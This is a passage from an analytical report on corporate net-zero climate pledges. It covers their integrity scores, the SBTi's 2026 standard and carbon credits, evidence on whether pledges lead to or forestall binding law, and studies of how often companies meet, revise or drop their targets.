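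Weak pledges also hurt the companies that keep strong ones. If customers and investors cannot tell the two apart, both earn the same good reputation, but the strong pledge costs far more. For example, the SBTi approved the targets of the ultra-fast fashion company Shein as consistent with 1.5°C. Hans and Mooldijk (2026) note in *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0*, an assessment by the research group NewClimate Institute, that this puts Shein in the same category as H&M Group, despite what they call substantial differences in the integrity of the two companies' strategies.

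McKenna and her colleagues agreed with those who see voluntary pledges as a route to law, but objected to stopping at the pledge. They wanted campaigns to recruit leaders and test good practice, standards bodies to write that practice down, and governments to turn it into law, starting with disclosure by large companies. McKenna describes an "ambition loop" and cites Canada's national carbon price, which built on schemes in several provinces and had public support from major companies. But the legal route has been uneven, and the EU has since weakened or delayed its main rules on corporate climate accountability.

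### How pledges score

Data from Net Zero Tracker, a project run by four research organisations with the help of hundreds of volunteers, can be used to test the greenwashing charge on a large scale. The project follows about 4,000 countries, regions, large cities and listed companies, and a pledge passes only if it meets all seven minimum criteria. Some criteria are procedural, such as having an interim target, a plan and regular progress reports. Others concern substance, requiring that the target cover all greenhouse gases and all three scopes, and that the organisation set clear conditions on offsetting.

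*Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (Straub, Smit et al., 2025) found that only 7% of companies with net-zero targets passed (90 of 1,245), along with 6.5% of states and regions (14 of 216) and 4% of cities (13 of 337). The number of companies that passed had doubled in a year, from 45. *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (Net Zero Tracker, 2026) found that the pass rate for companies had risen again by November 2026, to 11%, or about 137 of the 1,246 with targets.

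Scope 3 is the most visible weakness. In 2026, 93% of company targets covered Scopes 1 and 2, but only 48% covered Scope 3 fully and another 24% covered it in part, according to Sustainability Online's *64% of the world's largest companies have net-zero targets* (2026). More than half of corporate net-zero targets therefore leave out some or all Scope 3 emissions, the gap that let our first firm advertise a 4% cut as net zero.

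The 11% pass rate shows that complete pledges are rare, but not that the other 89% are empty, since a pledge that meets six of the seven criteria fails just as one that meets none does. If 73% of companies met each criterion, and meeting one had nothing to do with meeting another, only 11% would meet all seven. Companies do much better on individual criteria. For example, 78% of those with targets now have an implementation plan, up from 69% in 2025.

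The criteria also measure how a pledge is designed, not what happens afterwards. A company can pass all seven and still miss its target, or cut its emissions quickly and fail because it has never published a policy on offsets. Pass rates can also rise while companies become less ambitious. Among the world's 50 largest listed companies, Net Zero Tracker found that more had weakened or dropped their targets than had strengthened them.

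Guterres asked McKenna for a progress review two years after the original report, and she called the result "a story of imperfect progress". The number of listed companies with targets had grown by 23% since June 2023, to 1,145, and a quarter of the 23,000 companies reporting to the disclosure organisation CDP said they had a transition plan. But only 2% of the companies that reported a plan disclosed against all 21 of CDP's indicators of a credible one. The review found organisations "lagging badly" on phasing out fossil fuels and on countering the fossil fuel industry's lobbying. Following either recommendation would cost many companies a lot, while publishing a plan is fairly cheap. McKenna concluded that voluntary efforts were "not sufficient for the scale and pace of change we need to see".

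### Whether strict standards drive pledgers away

Defenders of looser pledges reply that a demanding standard can backfire. A company that expects critics to attack every gap in its target may decide not to set one, or may keep quiet about the target it has, which is called "greenhushing". Straub and colleagues note that some analysts think greenhushing is replacing greenwashing. They also report that Shell and some other oil companies left an SBTi advisory group because they rejected standards that would rule out new fossil fuel exploration.

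A company that keeps its climate target private may still cut its emissions, but outsiders cannot check the target and competitors cannot copy it.

How much it matters that a strict standard deters firms from joining depends on which firms it deters. Suppose a loose standard attracts 100 similar firms that each cut emissions by 5%, and a strict one attracts ten that each cut by 50%. The total cut is the same. But if most of the 100 firms would have made their cuts anyway, as often happens when firms replace worn-out equipment with more efficient models, the strict standard causes a larger reduction.

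The counts of targets show little sign that the 2022 report deterred companies from pledging in the years just after it. The number of large listed companies with net-zero targets rose from 929 in 2023 to 1,145 in 2024 and 1,245 in 2025. Growth then stopped, at 1,246 in 2026, but political hostility to net zero in the United States also grew louder that year, and the totals can't separate its effect from the report's. They also don't show how many companies would have pledged under easier rules.

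### The SBTi and the fight over credits

The SBTi had to make this choice in public. The expert group had named it as one of the bodies that could verify pledges, so the group's scheme depends partly on how strict the SBTi's rules are.

In April 2024 the SBTi's trustees announced that companies would be able to use certificates, including carbon credits, against their Scope 3 emissions. The SBTi had not previously let companies count credits as cuts towards their targets. Staff wrote a protest letter calling for the chief executive, Luiz Amaral, and the trustees responsible to resign. Within days the trustees said that no rule had changed. Amaral left that summer, citing personal reasons, and the SBTi published an evidence review that found various types of carbon credit did not deliver the promised reductions.

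The trustees were responding to a real difficulty. Many companies were struggling to meet their Scope 3 targets because they could not order a supplier, such as a steelmaker on another continent, to replace a furnace. Credits would have let them pay for cuts elsewhere while their suppliers caught up. But if credits cost $10 a tonne, our first firm could have cancelled its 90 Mt on paper for $900 million a year without any supplier changing anything, and it would have had less reason to ask them to.

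Version 2.0 of the SBTi's Corporate Net-Zero Standard, published on 11 June 2026, does not for now allow companies to offset emissions in their value chains, according to Carbon Pulse's *SBTi unveils new Corporate Net-Zero Standard* (2026). The SBTi's *The new Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* describes credits as "a complement and not a substitute" for cuts.

Companies that buy credits get optional recognition instead, at three levels that Hans and Mooldijk set out:

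- "Engaged" companies take responsibility for 1% of their ongoing emissions, meaning those they have yet to eliminate.
- "Advanced" companies cover 10%, either tonne for tonne or by setting aside $20 a tonne.
- "Leadership" companies cover all of them with a budget of $80 a tonne, and spend whatever is left after buying verified reductions or removals on other climate projects.

For our first firm, with 96 Mt of remaining emissions, the advanced level would cost up to $192 million and the leadership level about $7.7 billion. Even after paying, the firm would have to report all 96 Mt. From 2035, companies will also have to support carbon removals equal to at least 1% of their total emissions, or about 1 Mt for this firm.

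Critics of offsetting won that argument, but the SBTi relaxed other rules at the same time. Companies no longer have to set a net-zero target under the Net-Zero Standard. They can choose among several kinds of Scope 3 target, including targets for how many of their suppliers have climate plans, and Hans and Mooldijk know of little evidence that those work. Some companies are allowed to leave the emissions from using their products out of their near-term targets. For a carmaker, that would exclude most of its footprint.

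The new version is stricter in some respects. Companies must have a transition plan approved by their highest governing body, and those that earn money from unabated fossil fuels must commit to phasing out that revenue. The SBTi, which previously checked only targets, will also check progress. But companies pursue their targets on a "best-efforts basis" and can submit new targets under the old rules until 31 January 2028.

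Hans and Mooldijk worry that this flexibility will turn the SBTi into a campaign for recruiting companies, whose approval no longer separates ambitious targets from minimal ones. Business groups were more pleased with the standard. WBCSD's *What the SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2 means for businesses* (2026), which presents the views of an alliance that promotes natural climate projects, welcomes it for finally addressing the emissions companies still produce on the way to net zero.

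The SBTi has some reason to keep companies happy, because more than 11,000 have set targets through it and it cannot make them stay. In its own survey, 95% of companies said that having a science-based target had benefited their reputation, and 86% reported faster decarbonisation. Both figures are self-reported, but the first is easy to believe, and the benefit to reputation makes even a weak standard valuable to a company that does not plan to do much.

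### What small organisations can manage

A fairer complaint about strict standards is that many organisations cannot meet them. Measuring Scope 3 emissions means collecting data from suppliers, and independent verification costs money that a small manufacturer or a city in a poor country may not have. According to Net Zero Tracker, 68% of large cities in G7 countries have net-zero targets, compared with 5% in low-income countries.

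The expert group anticipated this by writing its criteria for large companies, financial institutions, cities and regions, and it said that smaller organisations would need help. Small and medium-sized businesses make up about 90% of firms worldwide and provide more than half of all jobs. Their emissions appear in the Scope 3 totals of the bigger companies they supply, so the group wants large companies to help their suppliers with data and technology.

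Its standards are also lower for cities than for companies. A city's plan has to cover emissions from transport, buildings and waste within its boundaries, and only large cities need to try to report the wider emissions from their spending. The Global Covenant of Mayors' *Integrity Matters for Cities, States, and Regions* (2023) contains follow-up recommendations for subnational governments. At COP31 in November 2026, the reporting standards body GRI launched a tool that cities and regions can use to compare their efforts with the UN recommendations, according to Eco News' *Empowering cities to deliver on net-zero commitments* (2026).

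The SBTi made a similar allowance in version 2.0. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard 2.0* explains that small companies everywhere, and medium-sized ones in lower-income countries, have fewer core requirements. They still have to set five-year targets for Scopes 1 and 2.

However, lack of capacity cannot explain most of the low scores. The companies that Net Zero Tracker assesses can afford to count their emissions. They are among the world's 2,000 largest listed companies, and those with targets have combined annual revenue of nearly $40 trillion.

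## Whether pledges lead to binding law or delay it

The expert group called for regulation because it believed that pledges make laws easier to pass. Pledgers can form a coalition to support a rule and develop what it would need, such as agreed ways to count emissions.

Pledges could also crowd out a law, and some companies may make them for exactly that reason.

### Catalytic cooperation

Economists usually describe climate change as a free-rider problem. Each country pays for its own cuts while everyone shares the benefit, so each would rather let the others act, and only a treaty with penalties can get them all to move. Thomas Hale, a political scientist at Oxford, thinks this is the wrong diagnosis for much of climate policy. Hale (2018), in *Catalytic Cooperation*, argues that the difficulty lies in starting action and spreading it, and that a critical mass of early movers can gradually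 change the costs and benefits for everyone else. The journal version, Hale (2020), names three features of climate policy that make this possible:

- Joint goods: a measure that helps the whole world can also benefit whoever takes it. A city that replaces its diesel buses gets cleaner air whatever other cities do.
- Differing preferences: some actors want to cut emissions more than others, and the keenest will go first without any guarantee.
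- Increasing returns: each action makes the next one cheaper or more attractive, as when early buyers of solar panels help to bring the price down.

Suppose ten states are deciding whether to require clean power. The most willing state would pay up to $100 for each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided, the next $90, and so on down to $10. The measure costs $100 a tonne at first, and each state that adopts it lowers the cost by $10 for the rest. The first state adopts it, the cost falls to $90, the second state follows, and eventually all ten have acted without a treaty or a penalty. But if each adoption lowers the cost by only $5, the second state declines because the cost is still $95, and no other state adopts the measure.

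Even when early movers make a binding law easier to pass, governments still have to pass it, and a state that depends on coal and will accept no losses will hold out to the end. Hale acknowledged this problem in December 2020 in *The Paris Agreement survived the Trump administration*, writing that the agreement "lacks coercive tools to address laggards". Hale also expected industries that depend on fossil fuels to fight harder as countries moved away from those fuels.

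### The ambition loop in Canada

McKenna's "ambition loop" applies a similar idea to companies and governments. Provinces and companies that act early show ministers that a policy can work, ministers then adopt a firmer policy, and companies invest more because they can rely on it. Companies say they would respond this way. The 2024 review by the UN High-Level Expert Group cites a report on leading companies in which 90% said they were prepared to invest more if governments removed barriers in their sectors, though this does not commit them to doing so.

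Her example is Canada, where she was environment minister from 2015 to 2019. Alberta began pricing emissions from large industrial plants in 2007, British Columbia introduced a carbon tax in 2008, and Quebec opened a carbon market in 2013. According to *Federalism and Climate Change* (2023), the first 25 years of Canadian climate policy produced no effective national results, and almost all the successes came from the provinces. According to the Government of Canada's *Provincial and territorial key actions and collaboration opportunities*, the national plan of 2016 set out to build on what the provinces had done. Parliament passed a national carbon price in 2018.

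Canada's national carbon price is a good example of local action leading to national policy, but a weaker one of pledges leading to law. The provincial schemes were already laws, so a refinery in Alberta had to pay whether or not it had made a pledge. Major companies helped by publicly backing the national price, which a company can do without a net-zero target.

The national price also relied on compulsion. In September 2016 McKenna announced that the federal government would impose a price on provinces that did not adequately regulate emissions themselves. She called it a "backstop", according to Fortune's *Canada Will Impose Nationwide Carbon Price* (2016). Without it, the provinces least willing to act could have stayed out, like the coal state in the example above.

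In April 2025 Prime Minister Mark Carney's government ended one part of the law, the six-year-old charge that consumers paid on fuel. The price on industrial emissions remains, and Carney campaigned on strengthening it. The Canadian Renewable Energy Association's *New era for industrial carbon pricing in the works* reports that his government is reviewing the minimum price that provinces must meet, and that it agreed to support a pipeline in return for Alberta backing the industrial price.

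### Crowding out

The best-known evidence for crowding out comes from Japan. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, the country suspended most of its reactors, and a campaign called *setsuden* ("saving electricity") asked households to turn off lights, unplug appliances and use less air conditioning. About four years later, the political scientist Seth Werfel surveyed 12,000 people for *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017). He asked half of them to complete a checklist of the energy-saving steps they had taken, then asked everyone whether they would support a higher tax on carbon emissions.

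People who filled in the checklist were about 13% less likely than the others to support the tax. If half of the others supported it, for example, 43% to 44% of the checklist group would. The checklist group also ranked energy and the environment lower among national priorities.

According to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*, some people in the comparison group read a description of the campaign but got no checklist, and others read nothing about it. The distinction matters because a reminder of Fukushima alone could change someone's view of energy taxes.

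Werfel's follow-up surveys help explain the result. He sent the checklist to about 200 people who had not received it the first time, and those who ticked the most boxes turned most strongly against government action (Kubota, 2017, *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts*). A checklist with a single easy task had no significant effect. Werfel suggests that people who feel they have done enough do not want the government to make them do more. He also tested whether feeling morally good about oneself reduced support, but the results were inconclusive.

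The effect is small, but in a commentary quoted in climatechange.ie's *Why environmentally friendly behavior can reduce support for environmentally friendly policy*, Kaitlin Raimi of the University of Michigan thought it could decide a close election. Later studies differ on how common it is. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* describes a New Zealand experiment with 1,846 owners of small rural properties, where a message about the importance of individual action reduced support for climate policy in agriculture. *Moderating spillover* found that thinking about one's own sustainable behaviour rarely reduced support for policy and could increase it. Support fell only when the researchers described individuals, not industry, as bearing the policy's costs.

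Werfel's results may not apply to a law that makes companies meet their net-zero targets. His carbon tax would have fallen partly on the people he surveyed, and Canada's fuel charge also fell partly on households, whereas such a law puts the cost on industry, at least at first. His results also concern what households had done, whereas a net-zero pledge is a company's promise.

### Promises that forestall a law

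In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether voluntary action by companies weakens support for regulation. They ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials, three groups that tend to demand environmental rules. They asked people how much they supported a strict measure, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then described a voluntary effort by the industry and asked again.

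The voluntary efforts varied in depth and breadth. In deep efforts, companies promised that their containers would have 70% recycled content, compared with 30% in shallow ones. In broad efforts, every company in the industry took part, compared with only half in narrow ones.

Support for the strict measure fell in all three groups. Malhotra (2019) reports the effect of this shift in simulated contests between supporters and opponents of regulation. Supporters came out ahead in 68% of cases when there was no voluntary effort, 16% when the effort was broad but shallow, and 4% when it was broad and deep. The shallow effort therefore gave the industry about four-fifths of the protection of the deep one (52 of 64 percentage points) for much less work. Efforts that only half the industry joined made little difference.

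The experiment measured stated opinions about hypothetical packaging, and in an actual campaign opponents would point out how weak the industry's promise was. But the finding about breadth is useful for judging net-zero pledges. About 62% of the 2,000 largest listed companies have a net-zero target, which is closer to the experiment's narrow condition than to its broad one. If the results carry over, too few companies have targets for the pledges to reduce public support for regulation. An industry with only a handful of firms, such as frontier AI, can reach full participation far more easily.

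Economists had already worked out why a company might want this. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model the contest in three stages:

1. Companies decide how much to cut voluntarily.
2. The public decides whether to pay the cost of organising a campaign for a law.
3. If it does, the two sides lobby, and the outcome sets the legal requirement.

Companies look ahead and cut just enough in the first stage to make a campaign not worth the trouble in the second.

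In a simplified version, let *L* be the cut that a law would require, *b* the public's benefit from each tonne, *p* the chance that a campaign succeeds and *F* its cost. If companies have already cut *a* tonnes, a campaign pays off only if *p* × *b* × (*L* − *a*) is greater than *F*. The smallest cut that prevents a campaign is therefore:

*a* = *L* − *F* / (*p* × *b*)

Suppose a law would cut emissions by 100 million tonnes (Mt), the public values each tonne cut at $50, and a campaign for the law costs $2 billion, which is the value of 40 Mt of cuts. If the campaign is sure to succeed, companies have to cut 60 Mt voluntarily to prevent it. If its chance of success is 50%, they need to cut only 20 Mt. At 40%, they don't need to cut anything, because the campaign's expected benefit would be no more than its cost.

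In this model, voluntary cuts depend entirely on the threat of a law. The data partly fit this. Maxwell and colleagues used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat, and found that American companies reduced their toxic releases more when the threat was greater.

Forestalling a law does not always leave the public worse off. In the example where the campaign is certain to succeed, the law would bring $5 billion in benefits, or $3 billion after subtracting the $2 billion cost of the campaign. The voluntary cut of 60 Mt also brings $3 billion, needs no campaign, and costs companies less than the law would. But emissions are 40 Mt higher than under the law. If the campaigners count only the benefit to their own country or generation, the people who bear most of the damage from those 40 Mt have no part in the bargain.

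*Private Politics and Public Regulation* models activists, companies and a regulator over time, and finds that the option of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. Delays in cutting carbon dioxide are harmful because the gas builds up in the atmosphere. If a voluntary programme cuts 20 Mt a year but delays by five years a law that would cut 100 Mt a year, the extra emissions are 400 Mt.

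People who run pledge schemes know that pledges can delay binding law. Sarah Bloom Raskin, a former deputy US treasury secretary, and Bing Leng led a consultation for the UN climate secretariat on how to hold pledgers to account. Their *RAF Recommendations* (2024) advises voluntary initiatives to explain how they help to improve regulation and "are not a deterrent" to it. Raskin and Leng also want the secretariat to help governments turn the initiatives' standards into enforceable law, since accountability for a pledge is weak until a statute specifies what happens to those who break it.

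### What governments did with the pledge standards

Laws on corporate climate conduct can require companies to cut their emissions, to disclose them, or only to avoid misleading people about them. Disclosure requirements spread first. By 2022, jurisdictions phasing in at least some mandatory sustainability reporting made up nearly half of world GDP, according to the UN High-Level Expert Group.

The European Union went furthest toward binding law. Its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, adopted in 2022, requires large companies to publish their emissions and any climate transition plan they have. In a 2024 review, McKenna projected that it would cover about 50,000 companies. The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, adopted in 2024, required very large companies to find and address human rights abuses and environmental damage in their supply chains. It also required them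 to adopt and carry out a climate transition plan, with targets for 2030 and every five years after that to 2050.

Much of this came from the voluntary standards, including the five-year steps, the use of climate science to set targets and the attention to Scope 3. A company had to make its best efforts to align its business with 1.5°C, but missing a target was not in itself a breach. This resembles the obligation of conduct that the International Court of Justice found in the Paris Agreement. According to the 2024 review, no other law among the G20 countries required companies to adopt such plans as well as disclose them.

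The EU removed the duty to adopt a climate plan before it took effect. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed the Omnibus package to reduce paperwork and help European companies compete. Many investors and companies opposed it, according to an October 2025 op-ed published by the NewClimate Institute. The Parliament and the member states agreed on the final version that December and adopted it in February 2026. The reporting rules now cover only companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover. The Commission had estimated that its own, looser threshold would exempt about 80% of the companies, so fewer than 10,000 of the 50,000 probably remain covered. The due-diligence rules now start at 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and apply from July 2029.

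EU advertising rules were stricter about carbon credits. A 2024 consumer protection directive bans claims that a product has a neutral, reduced or positive effect on the climate when the claim relies on offsets. Member states must apply it from 27 September 2026. The brewery could no longer label its bottles "carbon neutral" based on its forest credits, though it could still buy the credits and say that it supports a forest. To advertise "net zero by 2040", it would need a detailed public plan that an independent expert checks regularly. If it made no climate claims, the directive would let it keep its gas burners. A separate proposal, the Green Claims Directive, would have made companies get environmental claims verified before using them, but negotiations stopped in June 2025 after the Commission said it intended to withdraw the proposal.

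California passed two climate disclosure laws in 2023. SB 253 requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in revenue to report their emissions, and SB 261 requires those with more than $500 million to report their climate-related financial risks. McKenna's review estimated that the state's rules would affect about 75% of the Fortune 1000. The laws matter more since March 2025, when the federal securities regulator stopped defending its own climate disclosure rule in court. The US Chamber of Commerce sued to stop both state laws. In November 2025 a federal appeals court blocked SB 261 while the appeal continued, but did not block SB 253.

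The expert group had also asked for a task force where regulators from different countries could coordinate their net-zero rules. A Taskforce on Net Zero Policy started work in December 2023 under Helena Viñes Fiestas, a Spanish financial regulator who had sat on the expert group. It compares national policies and advises governments. Its data for the 2024 review showed that G20 countries differ on whether companies must set a target or only disclose one, and that some policies do not mention 1.5°C.

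| Measure | What it obliges a company to do | Main dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU reporting directive | Disclose | Adopted 2022, narrowed February 2026 |
| EU due-diligence directive | Address harms in its supply chain; no longer adopt a climate plan | Adopted 2024, narrowed February 2026, applies from July 2029 |
| EU ban on offset-based product claims | Speak truthfully | Adopted 2024, applies from 27 September 2026 |
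| EU Green Claims Directive | Would have required verified claims | Proposed 2023, talks stopped June 2025 |
| California SB 253 | Disclose | Passed 2023, first reports due August 2026, Scope 3 due from 2027 |
| California SB 261 | Disclose | Passed 2023, on hold from November 2025 |
| UN taskforce | Nothing | Launched December 2023 |

None of these measures requires a company to cut its emissions. In *Accelerating the road to net-zero regulations* (2022), Derik Broekhoff of the Stockholm Environment Institute writes that net-zero regulation can serve two purposes. It can guard against greenwashing, and it can connect voluntary action to national goals by setting how fast each sector must cut emissions and how much it may offset. The surviving laws mostly serve the first purpose, and the deleted EU duty came closest to serving the second.

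### When pledges help a law to pass

Pledges and the standards behind them clearly influenced what these laws contain. A legislator in 2022 could use existing definitions of Scope 3, interim targets and transition plans. Writing the same law in 2012 would have been much harder. The influence of pledges on whether laws pass and last is less clear. Thousands of companies had net-zero targets when the EU removed the duty to have a transition plan, but there was not enough political support to save it.

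There is little sign in these cases that voluntary pledges crowded out binding law. Those who wanted the EU rules cut back mostly complained about cost and foreign competition, and seldom argued that voluntary pledges had made the rules unnecessary. But this is a weak test, because crowding out would be most successful where nobody proposed a law at all, and a list of laws omits those cases.

A credible threat of law seems to matter for both mechanisms. Companies that expect a rule have reason to prepare for it and help write it, but also to do just enough to avoid it. When the threat fades, both reasons disappear, so pledges should weaken. Net Zero Tracker found that more of the 50 largest listed companies had weakened or dropped their targets than had strengthened them, which fits this prediction, but political pressure from Washington could have produced the same result.

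Pledges look most likely to lead to binding law when a group of companies already bears a cost and wants its rivals to bear it too. Apple and Microsoft, which were already publishing their Scope 3 emissions, backed SB 253 before it passed. Something similar could happen in fashion, where H&M Group would gain from a rule that made Shein match its commitments. H&M has promised to use only renewable electricity across its supply chain, while Shein's 2030 target allows its emissions to more than double from 2021, according to the NewClimate Institute's op-ed.

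Such support tends to extend only to what the leading companies already do. Apple supported SB 253, which requires companies to report Scope 3 emissions, but that reporting cost Apple little beyond what it was already spending. A legal limit on those emissions would cost it a lot, so its support for SB 253 is weak evidence that it would support a limit.

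## Whether pledges are kept, revised or dropped

A pledge can replace a law, or prepare the way for one, only if the company still stands by it years later. Most net-zero pledges are due in 2040 or 2050, so nobody knows yet whether companies will keep them. The best evidence comes from an older, less ambitious set of targets that ended in 2020.

### The targets that ended in 2020

*Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2023) tracked 1,041 companies that had reported a 2020 target to the disclosure organisation CDP. *Nature Climate Change* published a version in 2025. The study included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered over 80% of a company's Scope 1 or 2 emissions. The companies emitted 2.5 billion tonnes directly in 2020, about 5% of the world total, and had promised to cut emissions by an average of 3% a year.

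| Outcome | Companies | Share of all 1,041 | Share of the 721 that reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 61% | 88% |
| Missed the target | 88 | 8% | 12% |
| Reported no outcome | 320 | 31% | – |

The companies known to have met their targets make up 88% of those that reported an outcome and 61% of all those that made a promise. The success rate for the whole group would be 88% if the 320 companies that reported no outcome met their targets as often as the others did, 76% if half of them did, and 61% if none did.

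The vanished companies may have done worse. Jiang and colleagues found that they were more likely to be behind schedule in earlier years, which fits with companies ceasing to report when the news is bad. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, because only 15% of them happened in 2020 itself.

But some companies may have met their targets and said so elsewhere. A separate database of American companies, described below, shows that some switched from CDP to reporting only in their own publications. The true rate is probably between the two figures.

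Even 61% is better than critics who see pledges as mere advertising might expect. However, the targets were fairly easy to meet, since they left out Scope 3, required cuts of 3% a year, and came due in a year when lockdowns shut offices and factories. The companies that set them also tended to have better environmental ratings than other firms.

### What happens to a company that misses

Companies that miss an earnings target often see their share price fall, and their chief executives can lose part of a bonus or their job. Jiang and colleagues found almost no similar consequences when companies missed a climate target.

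The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets. Of those reports, 26 acknowledged that the company had fallen short, and only 16 did so in plain words such as "missing". None of the companies issued a press release about it. The news media covered three failures, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan Activewear, and all three companies had already admitted them in their own reports. The researchers found no coverage of the targets that had disappeared.

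Neither share prices nor trading volumes moved significantly when CDP released the outcomes on 11 October 2021. The researchers also ran a difference-in-differences test, comparing changes at companies that missed their targets with changes at companies that met them, and found no significant effect on shareholder proposals, the tone of media coverage or environmental ratings.

Announcing a target improved companies' reputations. In the same sample, 194 companies announced new targets between 2010 and 2021, drawing 218 news articles. Their scores for environmental media coverage then rose by 1.3%, and their scores from two rating providers rose by 2.1% and 3.9%. Share prices did not respond to announcements either.

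A test on 88 companies could miss a small penalty. But similar methods detected the modest gains from announcing a pledge, so a large penalty would probably have shown up.

The few companies whose missed targets attracted attention may have been hurt by it. Over about two weeks around the news articles, Kraft Heinz's shares did nearly 6% worse than expected and FedEx's about 4% worse, and both companies faced environmental shareholder proposals the following year. Other news could have moved the shares, and two companies are too few to prove much, but it is plausible that a missed target can hurt a company when people hear about it.

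In a summary of the study for Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum, Lu, Kim and Jiang suggest that companies should publish their emissions results on dates fixed in advance, as they do with earnings. A journalist or fund manager would then know when to look, and would notice if nothing appeared.

Most of the binding rules that have followed net-zero pledges are disclosure laws. But in countries that required environmental disclosure, fewer companies met their targets and more targets disappeared. This may be because companies with a legal duty to publish their emissions see less reason to also fill in CDP's voluntary questionnaire. Still, the result does not support the idea that disclosure alone makes companies keep their promises.

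### How often companies rewrite their targets

A company that expects to miss a target can also change it before the deadline. Studying these changes requires knowing what each company promised in each year, and until recently nobody had a full record for the United States.

Aldy, Toffel and colleagues (2026) built a database of corporate emission targets for *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape*, a paper the National Bureau of Economic Research issued in October. The database covers 2,986 companies in the Russell 3000, an index that represents about 98% of the American stock market by value, and the targets they announced from 2000 to 2024.

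A statement counts as a measurable target only if it looks forward, says what kind of target it is, gives an amount and names a year. "We aim to be greener" fails the test, while "we will halve our emissions by 2030" passes. The team built the database in several rounds:

1. Research assistants read each company's annual reports, regulatory filings and sustainability reports, and recorded every target. Two people coded some of the companies separately and then settled their differences.
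2. A quality controller checked each entry against the source, and searched again wherever an assistant had found no target.
3. The team compared the results with CDP, the SBTi and other lists, and went back to the documents wherever there was a gap.
4. Language models built a second database from the same kinds of documents, and a person resolved each disagreement between the two.
5. The team emailed nearly 3,000 companies their own entries and asked for corrections.

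Of the companies with a target in 2023, 58% appeared only in the new database, 39% appeared in both it and CDP's data, and 3% appeared only in CDP's. Newspapers were a worse source. A language model searched articles from three business and general newspapers, which covered environmental topics at 374 of the companies. It identified targets at 27 of them, but company documents showed that another 301 had targets.

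About 1,000 of the companies had an emissions target by 2024, and 676 had pledged to reach net-zero emissions. Of the companies that had announced an emissions target, 83% had revised at least one before its target year. About 15% of the revisions made the target more ambitious, 42% made it less ambitious and 44% left its level unchanged (the total is 101% because of rounding).

For every revision that raised the level of a target, nearly three lowered it. The percentages count revisions, not companies, so a company that rewrites its targets every other year counts more than one that did it once. They end in 2024, before most of the political pressure of the second Trump administration.

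Aldy and colleagues sorted the revisions by the level of the target, not its date, and they do not claim that the 44% were only technical accounting changes. When PepsiCo moved its net-zero goal from 2040 to 2050 in 2025, the level stayed at zero, but the change allowed ten more years of emissions. If PepsiCo's net emissions would otherwise have fallen in a straight line to zero over 15 years, a straight-line fall over 25 years would raise its total emissions along the way by two-thirds.

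Aldy and colleagues write that it was much more common for companies to "advance" the target year, especially when they kept the level the same. If this means bringing the deadline forward, many of the 44% were improvements.

Some revisions are technical. A company that sells a factory has to recalculate its baseline, or it will appear to have cut emissions that only moved to the new owner. The Society for Corporate Governance's *climate targets face new pressures* (2026) distinguishes such recalibration from a "feasibility reset", where a company changes a target because its assumptions about money or technology proved wrong, and from a strategic retreat, where it lowers its ambition. The distinction is sensible, but companies choose which description to use, and calling a retreat a feasibility reset will usually make it sound better.

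Companies that keep trying also revise their pledges. The electric utility Xcel Energy missed its pledge to cut emissions per unit of output by 7% between 2004 and 2012. It also missed its next pledge, to cut total emissions by 23% from 2005 levels by 2017, according to the researchers' analysis of its power stations. In 2018 it promised an 80% cut by 2030. Another utility, AEP, began with a 4% cut over three years, raised its goal in stages, and now promises 80% by 2030 and net zero by 2050. AEP followed the path that supporters of voluntary pledges hope for, learning from small promises and then making bigger ones. Xcel may be doing the same, or its record may show that a utility can miss two targets and still get credit for a third.

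The number of companies with targets also fell by 7%, from 1,135 in 2023 to 1,056 in 2024, according to *Corporate climate targets often change before their deadlines* (Salvador, 2026). Some of the companies that no longer have a target may have reached their target year without setting a new one.

### How a pledge can be both held and revised

Other counts make pledges look very stable. Net Zero Tracker found in November 2026 that 92% of the governments and companies it follows had the same or a similar target status as a year earlier. *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) reports that 84% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 disclose climate goals. In the United States, where hostility to net zero is strongest, the share of tracked companies with a net-zero target fell only from 52% to 51%.

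The two sets of figures are compatible because they measure different things. The stocktake's 92% refers to whether an organisation has a target and of what general kind, while the Harvard team's 83% refers to whether a company changed the details. Suppose the brewery from earlier in this report finds its interim target of 100 tonnes by 2030 too hard and loosens it to 150, but keeps its promise of net zero by 2040. It has weakened its interim target, but its status is unchanged.

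The stocktake also compares only two consecutive years, while the Harvard database goes back as far as 2000. A company with a 16% chance of rewriting a target in any given year has an 83% chance of doing so at least once in ten years. Similarly, if 92% of organisations kept the same status each year, and all were equally likely to change, 57% would change at least once in ten years.

The 92% appears to cover every organisation the project tracks, including roughly 1,540 with no emissions target. A company with no target in either 2025 or 2026 would therefore count as having kept its status.

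The 50 largest listed companies have weakened more climate targets than they have strengthened, according to Net Zero Tracker's first analysis of corporate back-tracking. The analysis covers changes that a count of targets misses, such as weaker milestones, narrower coverage of emissions, and commitments downgraded to aspirations. Most of the weakening has happened since the start of 2024, mainly at financial institutions and oil and gas companies. These 50 companies may not be typical, and Net Zero Tracker plans a wider tool for early 2027.

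The changes are easy to miss. Tatlow (2026), in *Schrödinger's Net Zero Target*, describes several that Net Zero Tracker's volunteers found:

- Shell dropped its target of cutting the carbon intensity of its energy by 45% by 2035 and loosened its 2030 target from 20% to 15–20%, in small print on page 49 of a report.
- Volvo changed a 75% cut by 2030 to a range of 65–75%, and called it an adjustment.
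- Tractor Supply, an American farm supplies retailer, withdrew all its climate targets, which appeared as the fifth item in a list of five.

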